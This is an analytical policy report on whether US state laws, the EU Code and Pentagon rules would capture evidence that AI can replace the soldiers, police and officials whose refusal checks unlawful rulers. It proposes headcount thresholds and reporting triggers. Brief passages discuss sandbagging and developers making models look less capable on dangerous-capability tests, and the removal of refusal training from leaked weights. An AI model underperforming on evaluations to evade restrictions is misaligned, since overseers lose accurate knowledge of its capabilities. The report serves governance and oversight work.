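New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53, including the exception for lawful federal activity. Under that definition, the developer would not have to report the casework finding in New York either.

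The amendments also cut the maximum fines from the original act's $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Unlike California, New York requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership. If a developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. This would help officials find out who controls a developer, but not what those people do with its models.

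New York's act also defines a "person" to include companies and other nongovernmental groups but not governments, so a state that trained its own model to replace its officials would not count as a developer.

The two states also differ in how they plan to revise their laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers every year, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, New York's new office must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the act. It could recommend a wider definition of catastrophic risk, but legislators would have to adopt it.

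Whether Illinois's SB 315 would cover the casework finding also depends on whether it defines the covered risk as a closed list of physical and financial harms, and on whether it requires developers to report a test result before any harm occurs. A law that followed California on both points would not cover the finding.

### The federal position

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Developers had to report even if nothing had gone wrong, so the order worked more like a capability threshold than the states' incident rules do. Its examples of danger were weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, so a test of whether a model could do benefits casework probably would not have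 counted.

No comparable federal duty exists now. The 2026 bills and OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation are proposals, and would require developers to report only if Congress passed them into law. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it would not break the law by keeping the casework finding to itself.

A federal statute could also replace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both states can accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. New York State Senate bill S. 8828 requires developers who use this option to send the state copies of their federal reports. If Congress adopted SB 53's definition as the national standard, the law in every state could leave out the replacement of officials. ARI opposes using SB 53 as a federal standard because its enforcement is weak, but stronger enforcement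 of the same definition would not make the casework finding reportable.

### The smallest amendment

SB 53 would need several changes to cover a finding that AI can replace soldiers, police and officials. Legislators would have to add a political harm to the deaths and property damage it already covers, and a fourth kind of conduct to its list of three. They would probably also have to drop the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, because a government can automate its ministries over many years. The RAISE Act would need the same changes.

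The European Code needs much less amendment, because it already includes concentration of power. Even without an amendment, the AI Office could publish a note explaining how a model that replaces soldiers, police or officials might concentrate power. Developers would have to consider the note when they compile their lists of possible risks, because they must take account of relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. They could still reject the risk and keep their test results to themselves.

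The European Commission could require signatories to report these results by adding one sentence to Measure 7.3 of the Code, which sets out what a Model Report must contain about risks. It might read, for example, "Signatories will report all test results showing how far the model can do the work of soldiers, police or officials, whether or not they identify concentration of power as a systemic risk." The AI Office would then receive the casework finding by the time the model went on the market, and the developer would not first have to decide how much concentration of power was acceptable.

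The AI Office needs to see a developer's evidence to judge whether the developer was right to reject a risk. A developer could still object, with some force, that it should not have to send evidence about a risk it has rejected, because the Code exists to help companies comply with the AI Act, which concerns systemic risks.

The larger weakness is that a developer that never runs the test has nothing to report. The Commission could solve this by making concentration of power a fifth fixed risk in Appendix 1.4, so developers would always have to test for it. But developers would then also need measurable risk levels, including at least one their model had not yet reached, and nobody has written those levels.

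## What could a threshold on model capability look like?

A developer could set the threshold on remaining headcount, the number of people an operation still needs once AI does the rest. The developer would choose an operation that a ruler might carry out unlawfully, work out how many people it takes today, and measure how many it would take with a new model. Research on thresholds for other AI risks supplies much of the method. The harder questions are when AI has replaced someone and how much protection the remaining people provide.

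### Choosing the operation

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) lists criteria for choosing capability thresholds, which he calls tripwires. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.) One criterion is that the potential damage must be high even after society has had a chance to respond. A model that is good at fraud might fail this criterion, because banks would invest in better detection after the first incidents. A model that could help a ruler seize power unlawfully may meet it, because the police and courts who would normally organise the response are the people the ruler is replacing with AI.

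Another criterion is that the capability might arrive relatively soon. Karnofsky therefore considers AI that works like a remote employee and leaves out tasks that require physical presence. By this criterion, an operation that consists mostly of desk work is a better first choice than a military coup.

The test needs a specific task, such as finding, charging and detaining 300 opposition activists a month in one city. "Seizing power" is too vague, because nobody can say how many people it takes. The task's output has to stay fixed, because a model that let the same staff detain 3,000 people a month would make repression much worse without reducing the number of people the ruler depends on.

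A count of clerks and analysts gives little information about whether a president still needs the inner circle that Stead and Hobbs describe. A developer might therefore test a second operation, such as planning and commanding the deployment of troops in a capital.

### Listing the people it needs

The testers would then list everyone whose cooperation the operation requires, including people outside the agency. A judge may have to sign the warrants, and a technician at a telephone company may have to supply the locations. If the testers counted only the agency's own employees, the agency could appear to need fewer people by hiring a contractor.

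For each role, the testers would list the tasks that the operation needs. Former officials could help, because job descriptions leave out much of what people do. But the list should not include everything a good official does. For example, a clerk may notice that all the people named in the files on her desk are members of one political party. The ruler doesn't need her to notice this, so AI can replace her even if it can't notice such things.

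### Deciding when AI has replaced someone

A role should count as replaced only if AI does its tasks reliably enough, for long enough, and leaves nobody in the role who could refuse. For example, a developer might count an analyst as replaced if, over 30 working days, a model completes 95 percent of her cases to the standard the operation needs, without anyone having to see or approve them.

The right level of reliability depends on the task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example of a hacking threshold, which a model reaches if 10 percent of its attempts produce code that spreads through a network and causes damage. That level is sensible for an attacker who can keep trying, but an office could not function if it handled only 10 percent of its cases correctly.

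However, the testers should use the ruler's standard, which may be lower than a court's. A lawful police force cannot arrest the wrong person one time in five, but a ruler who mainly wants to frighten people might accept that error rate. He would still have some reason to care about accuracy. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how officers choose sides, in which indiscriminate terror topples regimes and selective terror protects them. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, and others have also studied this choice.

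Testers also need to measure how often a model completes whole cases correctly. Suppose a case has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model completes about 36 percent of cases without a mistake. Someone would have to fix the rest, and could then see what the office was doing.

The condition about refusal is the easiest to misapply. A supervisor who approves a thousand warrants a day without reading them is hardly a safeguard, but she still counts toward the headcount because the operation would stop if she stopped approving them. A ministry could meet a legal requirement for human approval with one such person. The headcount would show that she had replaced thirty supervisors, whereas a record that "a human approves each warrant" would not.

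It would be better to record the cost of the AI separately than to make it part of the threshold. Karnofsky's threshold for automated AI research requires AI to do all the tasks of a leading company's main research teams, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost. A developer that used the same cost limit here could miss a replacement that a ruler would buy, because a ruler might pay far more than a clerk's salary for AI that does the clerk's job and never objects.

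### An illustration with 400 people

The figures below are invented and describe no real agency or model. The operation is the monthly detention of 300 activists.

| Role | People needed today | People needed with AI | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, who choose and locate the targets | 150 | 10 | 7% |
| Clerks, who prepare warrants and records | 180 | 6 | 3% |
| Supervisors, who check and approve the work | 30 | 10 | 33% |
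| Field officers, who make the arrests | 35 | 35 | 100% |
| Engineers, who run the computer systems | 5 | 8 | 160% |
| Total | 400 | 69 | 17% |

Whether this model crosses a threshold depends on the measure. If the developer sets the threshold at 20 percent of the original total, or 80 people, the model crosses it. If the developer requires every role to shrink by at least half, the model does not cross it, because the operation needs as many field officers as before and more engineers.

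Requiring every role to shrink would be a mistake, because automated systems need engineers, and the number of engineers may rise even as almost everyone else leaves. Under that requirement, a ruler who had replaced 331 of his 400 people would remain below the threshold if he had also hired three technicians.

The total has a different weakness because it treats all people as equally important. Capozza's model is a strong challenge to this, since a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. If the model is right, replacing 174 clerks does little to help a general take the capital, while replacing 35 armed men might decide whether the coup succeeds. Clerks probably matter more in the operation above, where someone already holds power and uses the administration against opponents. But even there, just over half of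 the 69 people who remain are field officers, who would have to take activists from their homes by force.

A developer could give each role a weight, but nobody knows what the weights should be. It would be more honest to use the total to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold, and to report the full table with it. Readers could then see that this model can replace office staff but not police officers.

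### Setting a warning level and an action level

Regulators in other industries often set more than one risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear power. A yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 that a plant kills a member of the public is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

For remaining headcount, a developer might set a warning level at 50 percent and an action level at 20 percent (200 and 80 people in the illustration). At the warning level, the developer would test more often and tell a regulator. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues for such notice, which gives regulators time to prepare before a model reaches a dangerous level. The action level would call for restrictions, which a later section discusses.

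The gap between the levels has to allow for progress between tests. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given chance of success. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), METR's estimate for an 80 percent chance of success doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would almost triple in the six months between two tests.

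The number of people needed could also fall suddenly. If a model can do 19 of a clerk's 20 tasks, but the last one comes up in every case, the office may still need many of its clerks. Once the next model can do that task too, the office no longer needs most of them. An operation could therefore go from needing 300 people to needing 69, skipping the warning level. So the developer could also issue a warning when a model can do most of the tasks in a role, even if the number of people needed has barely changed.

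As with other thresholds, the developer should fix both levels before it sees any results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on them while designing the test. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, though it does not examine military uses.

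### The chance that nobody refuses

A simple formula shows why the number of people might matter. If each of *n* people refuses with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.03 percent with 400 people and about 25 percent with 69. By cutting his staff to about a sixth, the ruler makes complete obedience about 800 times more likely.

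One refusal seldom stops an operation, however, because a supervisor can usually give the file to someone else. Under the same assumptions, an operation that can survive up to four refusals has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding with 400 people and a 99 percent chance with 69. The smaller staff still helps the ruler a great deal, though four refusals might do more damage in a team of 69 because fewer colleagues could take over the work.

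### Why refusals come together

The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently. Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, argues that coups are *coordination games*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. An officer may face a firing squad for joining a coup that fails or resisting one that succeeds, so he tries to join the side he expects most other officers to support, even if he dislikes it.

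Plotters can win by changing these expectations. According to Orbach's review of the book, Singh advises them to seize the main broadcaster and announce that the coup has already succeeded, because officers who believe this will make it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to another review, in Australian Outlook. A coup's opponents can use the same tactic. During the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the impression that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and cancelled the attack on parliament.

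A variation on the 400-person example shows how much this changes the result. Suppose that nine times out of ten, the staff expect the operation to succeed, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing. The other one time in ten, they expect it to fail, and each person's chance of refusing rises to 19.1 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but people now tend to refuse together.

| Assumption | Chance that nobody refuses: 400 people | Chance that nobody refuses: 69 people |
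|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 0.03% | 25% |
| People share expectations, as in the variation above | 60% | 84% |
| Everyone always makes the same choice | 98% | 98% |

So the formula probably exaggerates both how well a large staff protects the public today and how much protection disappears when the staff shrinks. If everyone always makes the same choice, headcount makes no difference.

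When people do refuse together, they can be very powerful. In the variation, about 76 of the 400 people would refuse at once when they expected failure, compared with about 13 of the smaller staff. AI systems that simply follow orders would not wait to see which side was winning, so a ruler who used them would have far fewer people to convince.

Automation might also change how likely the remaining people are to refuse. A field officer who knows that the analysts and clerks have gone may conclude that nobody else will object, and obey. Or he may realise that the operation now depends on him, and refuse. The formula keeps *p* constant as *n* falls, so it could overestimate or underestimate the chance that someone refuses.

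Orbach criticizes Singh's theory, pointing out that seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from Ghana and arguing that ideology can matter more than Singh allows. In the attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides believed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, whatever the plotters claimed about their support. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

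In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. She takes this as a sign that loyalty outweighed coordination. If a few people acting on their convictions can stop a coup, headcount regains some of its importance, because it affects how many such people have a chance to act.

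### Can an acceptable risk determine the level?

Koessler and her colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which are defined by how likely and severe a harm may be. Risk thresholds are more principled, because people care about harm rather than test scores, but estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The researchers therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on that threshold to make decisions.

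Suppose a regulator decides that an unlawful operation should have at most a 5 percent chance of meeting no refusal. The refusal formula then gives the minimum number of people the operation must need. If each person refuses independently with a probability of 2 percent, the minimum is 149. It is 299 at 1 percent and 59 at 5 percent. With the shared expectations in the variation above, the minimum would be almost 2,900, so even the original staff of 400 would be far too small.

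Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to the truth, so the formula cannot determine the level. It does support the weaker conclusion that fewer people usually means less chance of refusal. The levels of 50 and 20 percent are a judgement about when to become worried, and a developer should present them that way. More generally, Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not be their only basis. They also consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide what risk is acceptable. This seems especially important here, since a company would otherwise decide how easily its customers could suppress dissent.

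Other AI thresholds also lack firm numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that existing threshold definitions are largely qualitative or describe only capabilities.

### What existing tests could contribute

Current tests could fill in parts of the table, but they measure what AI can do. For a headcount, testers would have to find out how many people are left.

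METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI agents' ability to do long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measure is useful evidence of how long a model can work alone, but a 50% success rate is far below what an office needs, and 16 hours is about two days of work, much less than a month. The tasks are also mostly technical, so they are closer to engineers' work than to clerks'.

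*Research and engineering tests.* Karnofsky mentions several tests of AI research, including RE-Bench, which gives AI agents a fixed time limit and compares them with human experts. These tests could help testers estimate how many engineers an automated ministry would need. But building a better model in a few hours is different from keeping a ministry's systems running for years. Karnofsky also warns that many key research tasks may take months to evaluate properly.

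*Hacking tests* could show whether an intelligence agency still needs some of its technical staff. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models available by the end of January 2026 for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The models quickly solved easy and medium-level security puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning, and often could not recover after a mistake. An agency could not rely on a model with that weakness to replace its staff. But OpenAI has since rated Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity, so a developer should not use these results to argue that current models still need close supervision. The laboratory's framework covers seven areas, from biological risks to collusion between AI agents, but none concerns replacing officials or police.

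*Occupational tests and simulated offices.* An occupational test gives a model a sample of real work, such as a file to summarise or a letter to write, and asks professionals to judge the result. It could cover much of what the analysts and clerks do. But the tester has already chosen the task and collected the documents, which may be a large part of the job. In a simulated office, the model does more of this work itself, because it has to find the files, write to colleagues and notice when something is missing. For a headcount, the simulation should also include colleagues who stall, lose documents or ask for instructions in writing.

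A threshold for replacing field officers would need robot trials, because only robots could reduce the number of officers in the field. A robot that can open doors and climb stairs in a laboratory may not be able to make an arrest on its own in a crowd when the person resists. Testers would also have to count the people who transport, charge and repair the robots.

### Turning test results into a headcount

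A developer would need to run a staffing trial to fill in the table directly. Testers could invent a city and its residents, then choose a lawful operation with similar tasks, such as tracing people who have ignored court fines and preparing the summonses. Experienced caseworkers would do the work without AI, at perhaps a twentieth of the full scale. Smaller and smaller teams would then do the same work with the model, until one could no longer keep up. The size of the smallest team that kept up for a month would give the remaining headcount for those roles.

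A trial like this resembles what Karnofsky calls a *limit eval*, the hardest test that is practical to run. It would be slow and expensive, so a developer would first use cheaper tests of skills that the full operation requires. If a model cannot prepare one correct summons from a complete file, it cannot run the office, and the developer does not need to hire the caseworkers. If the model passes all the cheaper tests, the developer has to run the staffing trial or assume that the model may have crossed the threshold.

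Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a large grantmaker's call for better tests, suggests how to make the trial more convincing. A high score should require a model to identify the necessary subtasks and link them together without supervision. The grantmaker also wants results to reflect real-world performance, and suggests comparing AI with both professionals and novices where relevant. The comparison with novices could be important here because a ruler who has lost his experienced officials might manage with a few loyal but unqualified people and a good model.

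Open Philanthropy also worries that models outgrow tests too quickly. It cites FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which the best models initially scored below 2 percent. When a harder tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A headcount would stay informative for longer, because there is still a large difference between an operation that needs 69 people and one that needs six.

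Developers could not run a staffing trial on every model. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the computing power used in training as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar view but notes that better data and methods can raise a model's abilities without more computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a specialised system may be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. A modest model trained on police records could be such a system, so developers should also test models they build for government work.

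### Testing without safeguards

As with other dangerous capabilities, the main test should use a version of the model without its usual refusals. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone with access to a model's weights may be able to undo its training to refuse. A government could steal the weights, download them if the developer has published them, or ask the developer for a version that refuses less. If testers left the refusals in place, they might record a headcount of 400 when the true number was 69.

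The developer should then repeat the test with the safeguards on, using the version that customers will receive. If the headcount is 69 without safeguards and 390 with them, almost all the protection comes from the model's refusals, and the developer knows how much protection would be lost by selling a less restricted version. If both numbers are 69, the refusals add no protection. This could easily happen when the work resembles ordinary administration.

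The testers should also give the model the best tools they can, since a ruler would. Open Philanthropy wants reports to describe how testers set up the model, including its instructions and the software around it. Without these details, readers would find it hard to tell whether a low score reflects the model or a careless test. Liu and colleagues treat deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, as a separate risk to test for.

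### Would the threshold come too late?

A threshold on the total across roles trips earlier than one that requires every role to shrink. In the illustration, the model crosses the action level while every field officer still has a job. A good objection to requiring every role to shrink is that the threshold will trip only when AI can do all the work, by which time the ruler has what he needs.

Some operations need no field officers, such as one that only cancels permits, audits taxes and blocks licences. Without those officers, the same operation starts with 365 people and ends with 34, or 9 percent of the original number. A developer that tests both a desk-based operation and one that requires force would get an earlier warning from the desk-based test.

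The timing of a threshold is still a dilemma. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study about limits on automated AI research, one participant says that red lines set too early could hold back beneficial development, and that those set too late are useless. Another warns that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it is connected to the abstract danger behind it. Counting the people needed to detain 300 activists is very concrete, so it could miss an operation that the developer never tested but that a ruler could use to do serious damage. Having two levels makes the timing less critical, because a false alarm at the warning level leads only to some extra testing and a report. Changing the tested operations from time to time would help with the second problem, but it would make results harder to compare from year to year.

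### Would developers train to the test?

Companies usually want high scores, so they may train their models on questions like those in a public test. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping some representative questions private and comparing results on the private and public questions. A staffing trial could use a new fictional city each time, with different laws and forms.

However, a good performance on this test brings restrictions, so developers would have a reason to make their models look less capable. A company could do this without changing the model, for example by giving the caseworkers poor software or too little time to learn it. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar concern about risk thresholds, which could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

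Independent testers would reduce this problem. They could also compare the results with what the company tells its customers. If its sales staff promise a ministry that the model will do the work of 300 caseworkers, and its safety team reports that the model can replace 20, at least one of those figures is wrong. This comparison would cost little and would be hard for the company to avoid, because it has to make the model sound useful to sell it.

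### Would publishing the results help autocrats?

A detailed staffing table could help a ruler decide whom to dismiss first, which is a clear example of the misuse that Longview Philanthropy asks its grant applicants to consider. A ruler already knows how many clerks he employs, but he may not know which ones he can do without, or how to arrange the software so that 16 people can do the desk work of 330 analysts and clerks.

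Developers could therefore publish the general method and whether a model has reached the warning or action level. They would give the full table, the software and the instructions only to a body that can check them. Outside researchers would find it harder to criticise the results, but this would still be better than keeping everything secret, because the public would know when the danger had increased.

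Singh's theory suggests another risk, which is that publishing a result could discourage officials from refusing. If they refuse partly because they expect others to, a headline that a government now needs only 69 people could persuade them that resistance is hopeless, even if the government had not bought the model or the 69 included every armed officer. A developer that publishes a result should therefore explain, at least in general terms, which people the operation still needs. In the illustration, it could truthfully say that nobody can be arrested unless police officers agree to make the arrests.

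## Could the trigger be how AI is used instead of what it can do?

A reporting duty could start when an army, police force or agency hands people's work to AI, regardless of how the model scores on tests. Some rules already work this way. For example, the US Defense Department has to tell Congress about autonomous weapons, and police in California need approval from local politicians before they buy drones. But most of these rules cover equipment and software, and don't require anyone to report how many soldiers or officials who could have refused an order will be replaced.

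### Timing, responsibility, secrecy and proof

Suppose an immigration agency employs 500 officers who decide whether to detain people, and it wants AI to make most of these decisions. A trigger based on use could apply when the agency signs the contract or when it hands these decisions to the AI. The contract comes earlier, but it may describe the AI only as an office assistant, and the agency may not yet know how it will use the system. The handover is easier to define, but by then the officers may be about to leave. A sensible rule might require a short notice at purchase and a full notice some months before the handover.

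Either notice would come later than a capability test, which can give a warning before any government has bought the model. But a use trigger can catch cases that a capability test misses, such as when the agency uses a model that has been on sale for years or one from a state laboratory with no safety framework.

A trigger based on use would put the reporting duty on the agency, whereas the laws on model developers apply to companies. One advantage is that the agency knows what its officers do, while a developer can only estimate it. But the agency may be misusing the AI, and a minister who plans to detain his opponents has good reason to report late or vaguely. Legislators could require the supplier to send a matching notice, so that an auditor would see if either was missing.

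Secrecy is a problem for both kinds of trigger, since a company can hide an internal test and a government can classify a purchase. But an ordinary agency would struggle to hide a handover to AI from its own staff, because 500 officers would know that their jobs were changing. An intelligence service could hide one much more easily.

It is easier to prove that an agency has handed work to AI than to prove that an AI could do the work. An auditor can use contracts, staff lists and records of who approved each decision, and doesn't have to judge whether a test in a simulated office is realistic. It is harder to show why people left. If 300 officers retire over four years and the agency doesn't replace them, it can say that it was saving money. A rule should therefore depend on who or what now decides the cases those officers handled.

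### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The most detailed precedent is a 2023 policy directive from the U.S. Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

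Many systems don't need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

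The directive sets no minimum number of people. An operator may select a whole group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the directive doesn't limit how many weapons one operator can control. One officer could therefore direct a very large number of armed drones without the senior review if she selected the targets. The review also wouldn't cover AI that replaced the staff officers who plan an operation, even though those officers could have refused.

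Congress has added three duties to report to its defence committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), this report must list the weapons that officials have approved, those that received a waiver and those still under review. The first annual report was due by 31 December 2025.

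Third, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, and to give the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

There is little public evidence about how well the system works. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In March 2026, almost three months after the first annual report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The committees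 may know much more than the public.

The duties can also miss important changes because they are tied to one directive. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes predictions from the doctrine that AI will start actions while humans monitor it and that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The duty to report changes to the directive does not seem to cover the doctrine, which is a separate document.

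Creating a new military command could also reduce the number of people who control a drone force, without using any new weapon that officials would have to approve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

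The directive may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. Some Democratic senators want to put rules on military AI into law instead. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) comes closest to a general use trigger. It defines "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include autonomous weapons, intelligence support for lethal targeting, and surveillance directed at the United States. The secretary of defense, who is in charge of the systems, would designate these uses and so would have a large say in what counted.

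Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would set requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons. One of its two sponsors, Jack Reed, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee after the Democrats won both houses in November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

New laws might still have limited effect. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has refused to follow some instructions in the 2026 defence act, or denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power. If the administration treated a reporting duty the same way, Congress would have to enforce it through funding, investigations or impeachment.

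### Rules for police forces and civilian agencies

| Rule | What starts the duty | Who reports to whom | Main gaps | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 481 | Police want to acquire military equipment or use it in a new way | Police to the city council or county board, in public | Most software | In force |
| US federal AI inventories | An agency uses AI or plans to | Agencies to the White House budget office and the public | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies | In force |
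| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers cut or leave posts empty because of AI | Large companies and federal agencies to the Labor Department | State and local police | A bill, introduced in November 2025 |
| EU AI Act register | A public authority is about to use certain high-risk AI | The authority to an EU database | Military and national security uses; police entries are not public | Adopted, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply |

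AB 481, which California passed in 2021, goes further than a reporting duty because elected officials have to agree first. The police write a policy for each type of military equipment, and the council votes on it at a public meeting. Every year the police report how they used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received, and the council can withdraw its approval.

San Francisco shows how this can work. In November 2022 its police proposed a policy that would have let them use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. The city's Board of Supervisors approved it, then reversed its decision a week later after protests. The police already owned the robots, so a rule that covered only purchases would have missed the change. However, the law lists equipment such as drones, armoured vehicles and certain weapons, so a police force could automate its detectives' work without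 asking anyone, unless the council had added the software to the list.

Federal inventories do cover software and include planned uses, so they can give early warning, but they have been unreliable. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that only five of the 20 agencies that reported uses of AI had given complete information. An entry describes what the AI is for, but the agency doesn't have to report how many people did the work before.

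The job-loss bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, is the only one of these rules that would require a count of people. Every quarter, employers would report how many workers they had laid off largely because of AI and how many posts they had decided not to fill. This comes close to measuring remaining headcount, but employers would report the figures only after the people had gone. A total for a whole department would also not distinguish 200 cooks from 200 officers who sign detention orders.

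Under the EU AI Act, authorities will have to register before using a covered system, such as one that decides who is entitled to public benefits. But the exemptions grow as the work gets closer to physical force. The public can look up a benefits system, only regulators can see the entry for a police system, and the Act does not apply to a system used only by the army.

### The limits in Anthropic's contract

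The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier's contract limits how its AI is used. Anthropic and three other AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The military and national security agencies reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

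In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said it had requested these exceptions during negotiations, while Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes them as existing safeguards that the Pentagon wanted to remove. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a "supply-chain risk" to national security.

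Anthropic sued, and one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. An appeals court upheld another designation, which still allows the Pentagon to remove the company's products from its systems. The rulings give Anthropic some protection against punishment, but the Pentagon can use other models instead of Claude. By 1 May it had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

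In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made this kind of limit harder for suppliers to impose. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the agency depends on or block its use. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

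The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less explicit. It refers to a "pattern of conduct" and doesn't say that asking for a restriction is enough to end a contract. The text also forbids unlawful surveillance, but that would not settle the dispute with Anthropic, whose exception would also have covered legal mass surveillance.

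The contract did have one intended effect of a use trigger, because it led the public to learn that the Pentagon wanted to keep both uses open. No law required anyone to announce this. It became public because one supplier objected and accepted the consequences, and Harris and Cho report that other contractors have since become more cautious. Suppliers may also find it harder to inform legislators privately. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

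A legal duty on the Pentagon to report its uses of AI would apply whichever company supplied the model. But it would be much weaker than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because the Pentagon could still go ahead with any use it reported.

### Two sample triggers

The two rules below are illustrations. No legislature or organisation has proposed this wording, and the numbers are invented.

> **Illustration 1: authorising officers.** Armed machines may operate only in groups of 50 or fewer. A different officer must authorise each group and be able to stop it. The force must tell the legislature's defence committee at least 60 days before raising the 50-machine limit or giving one officer more than one group.

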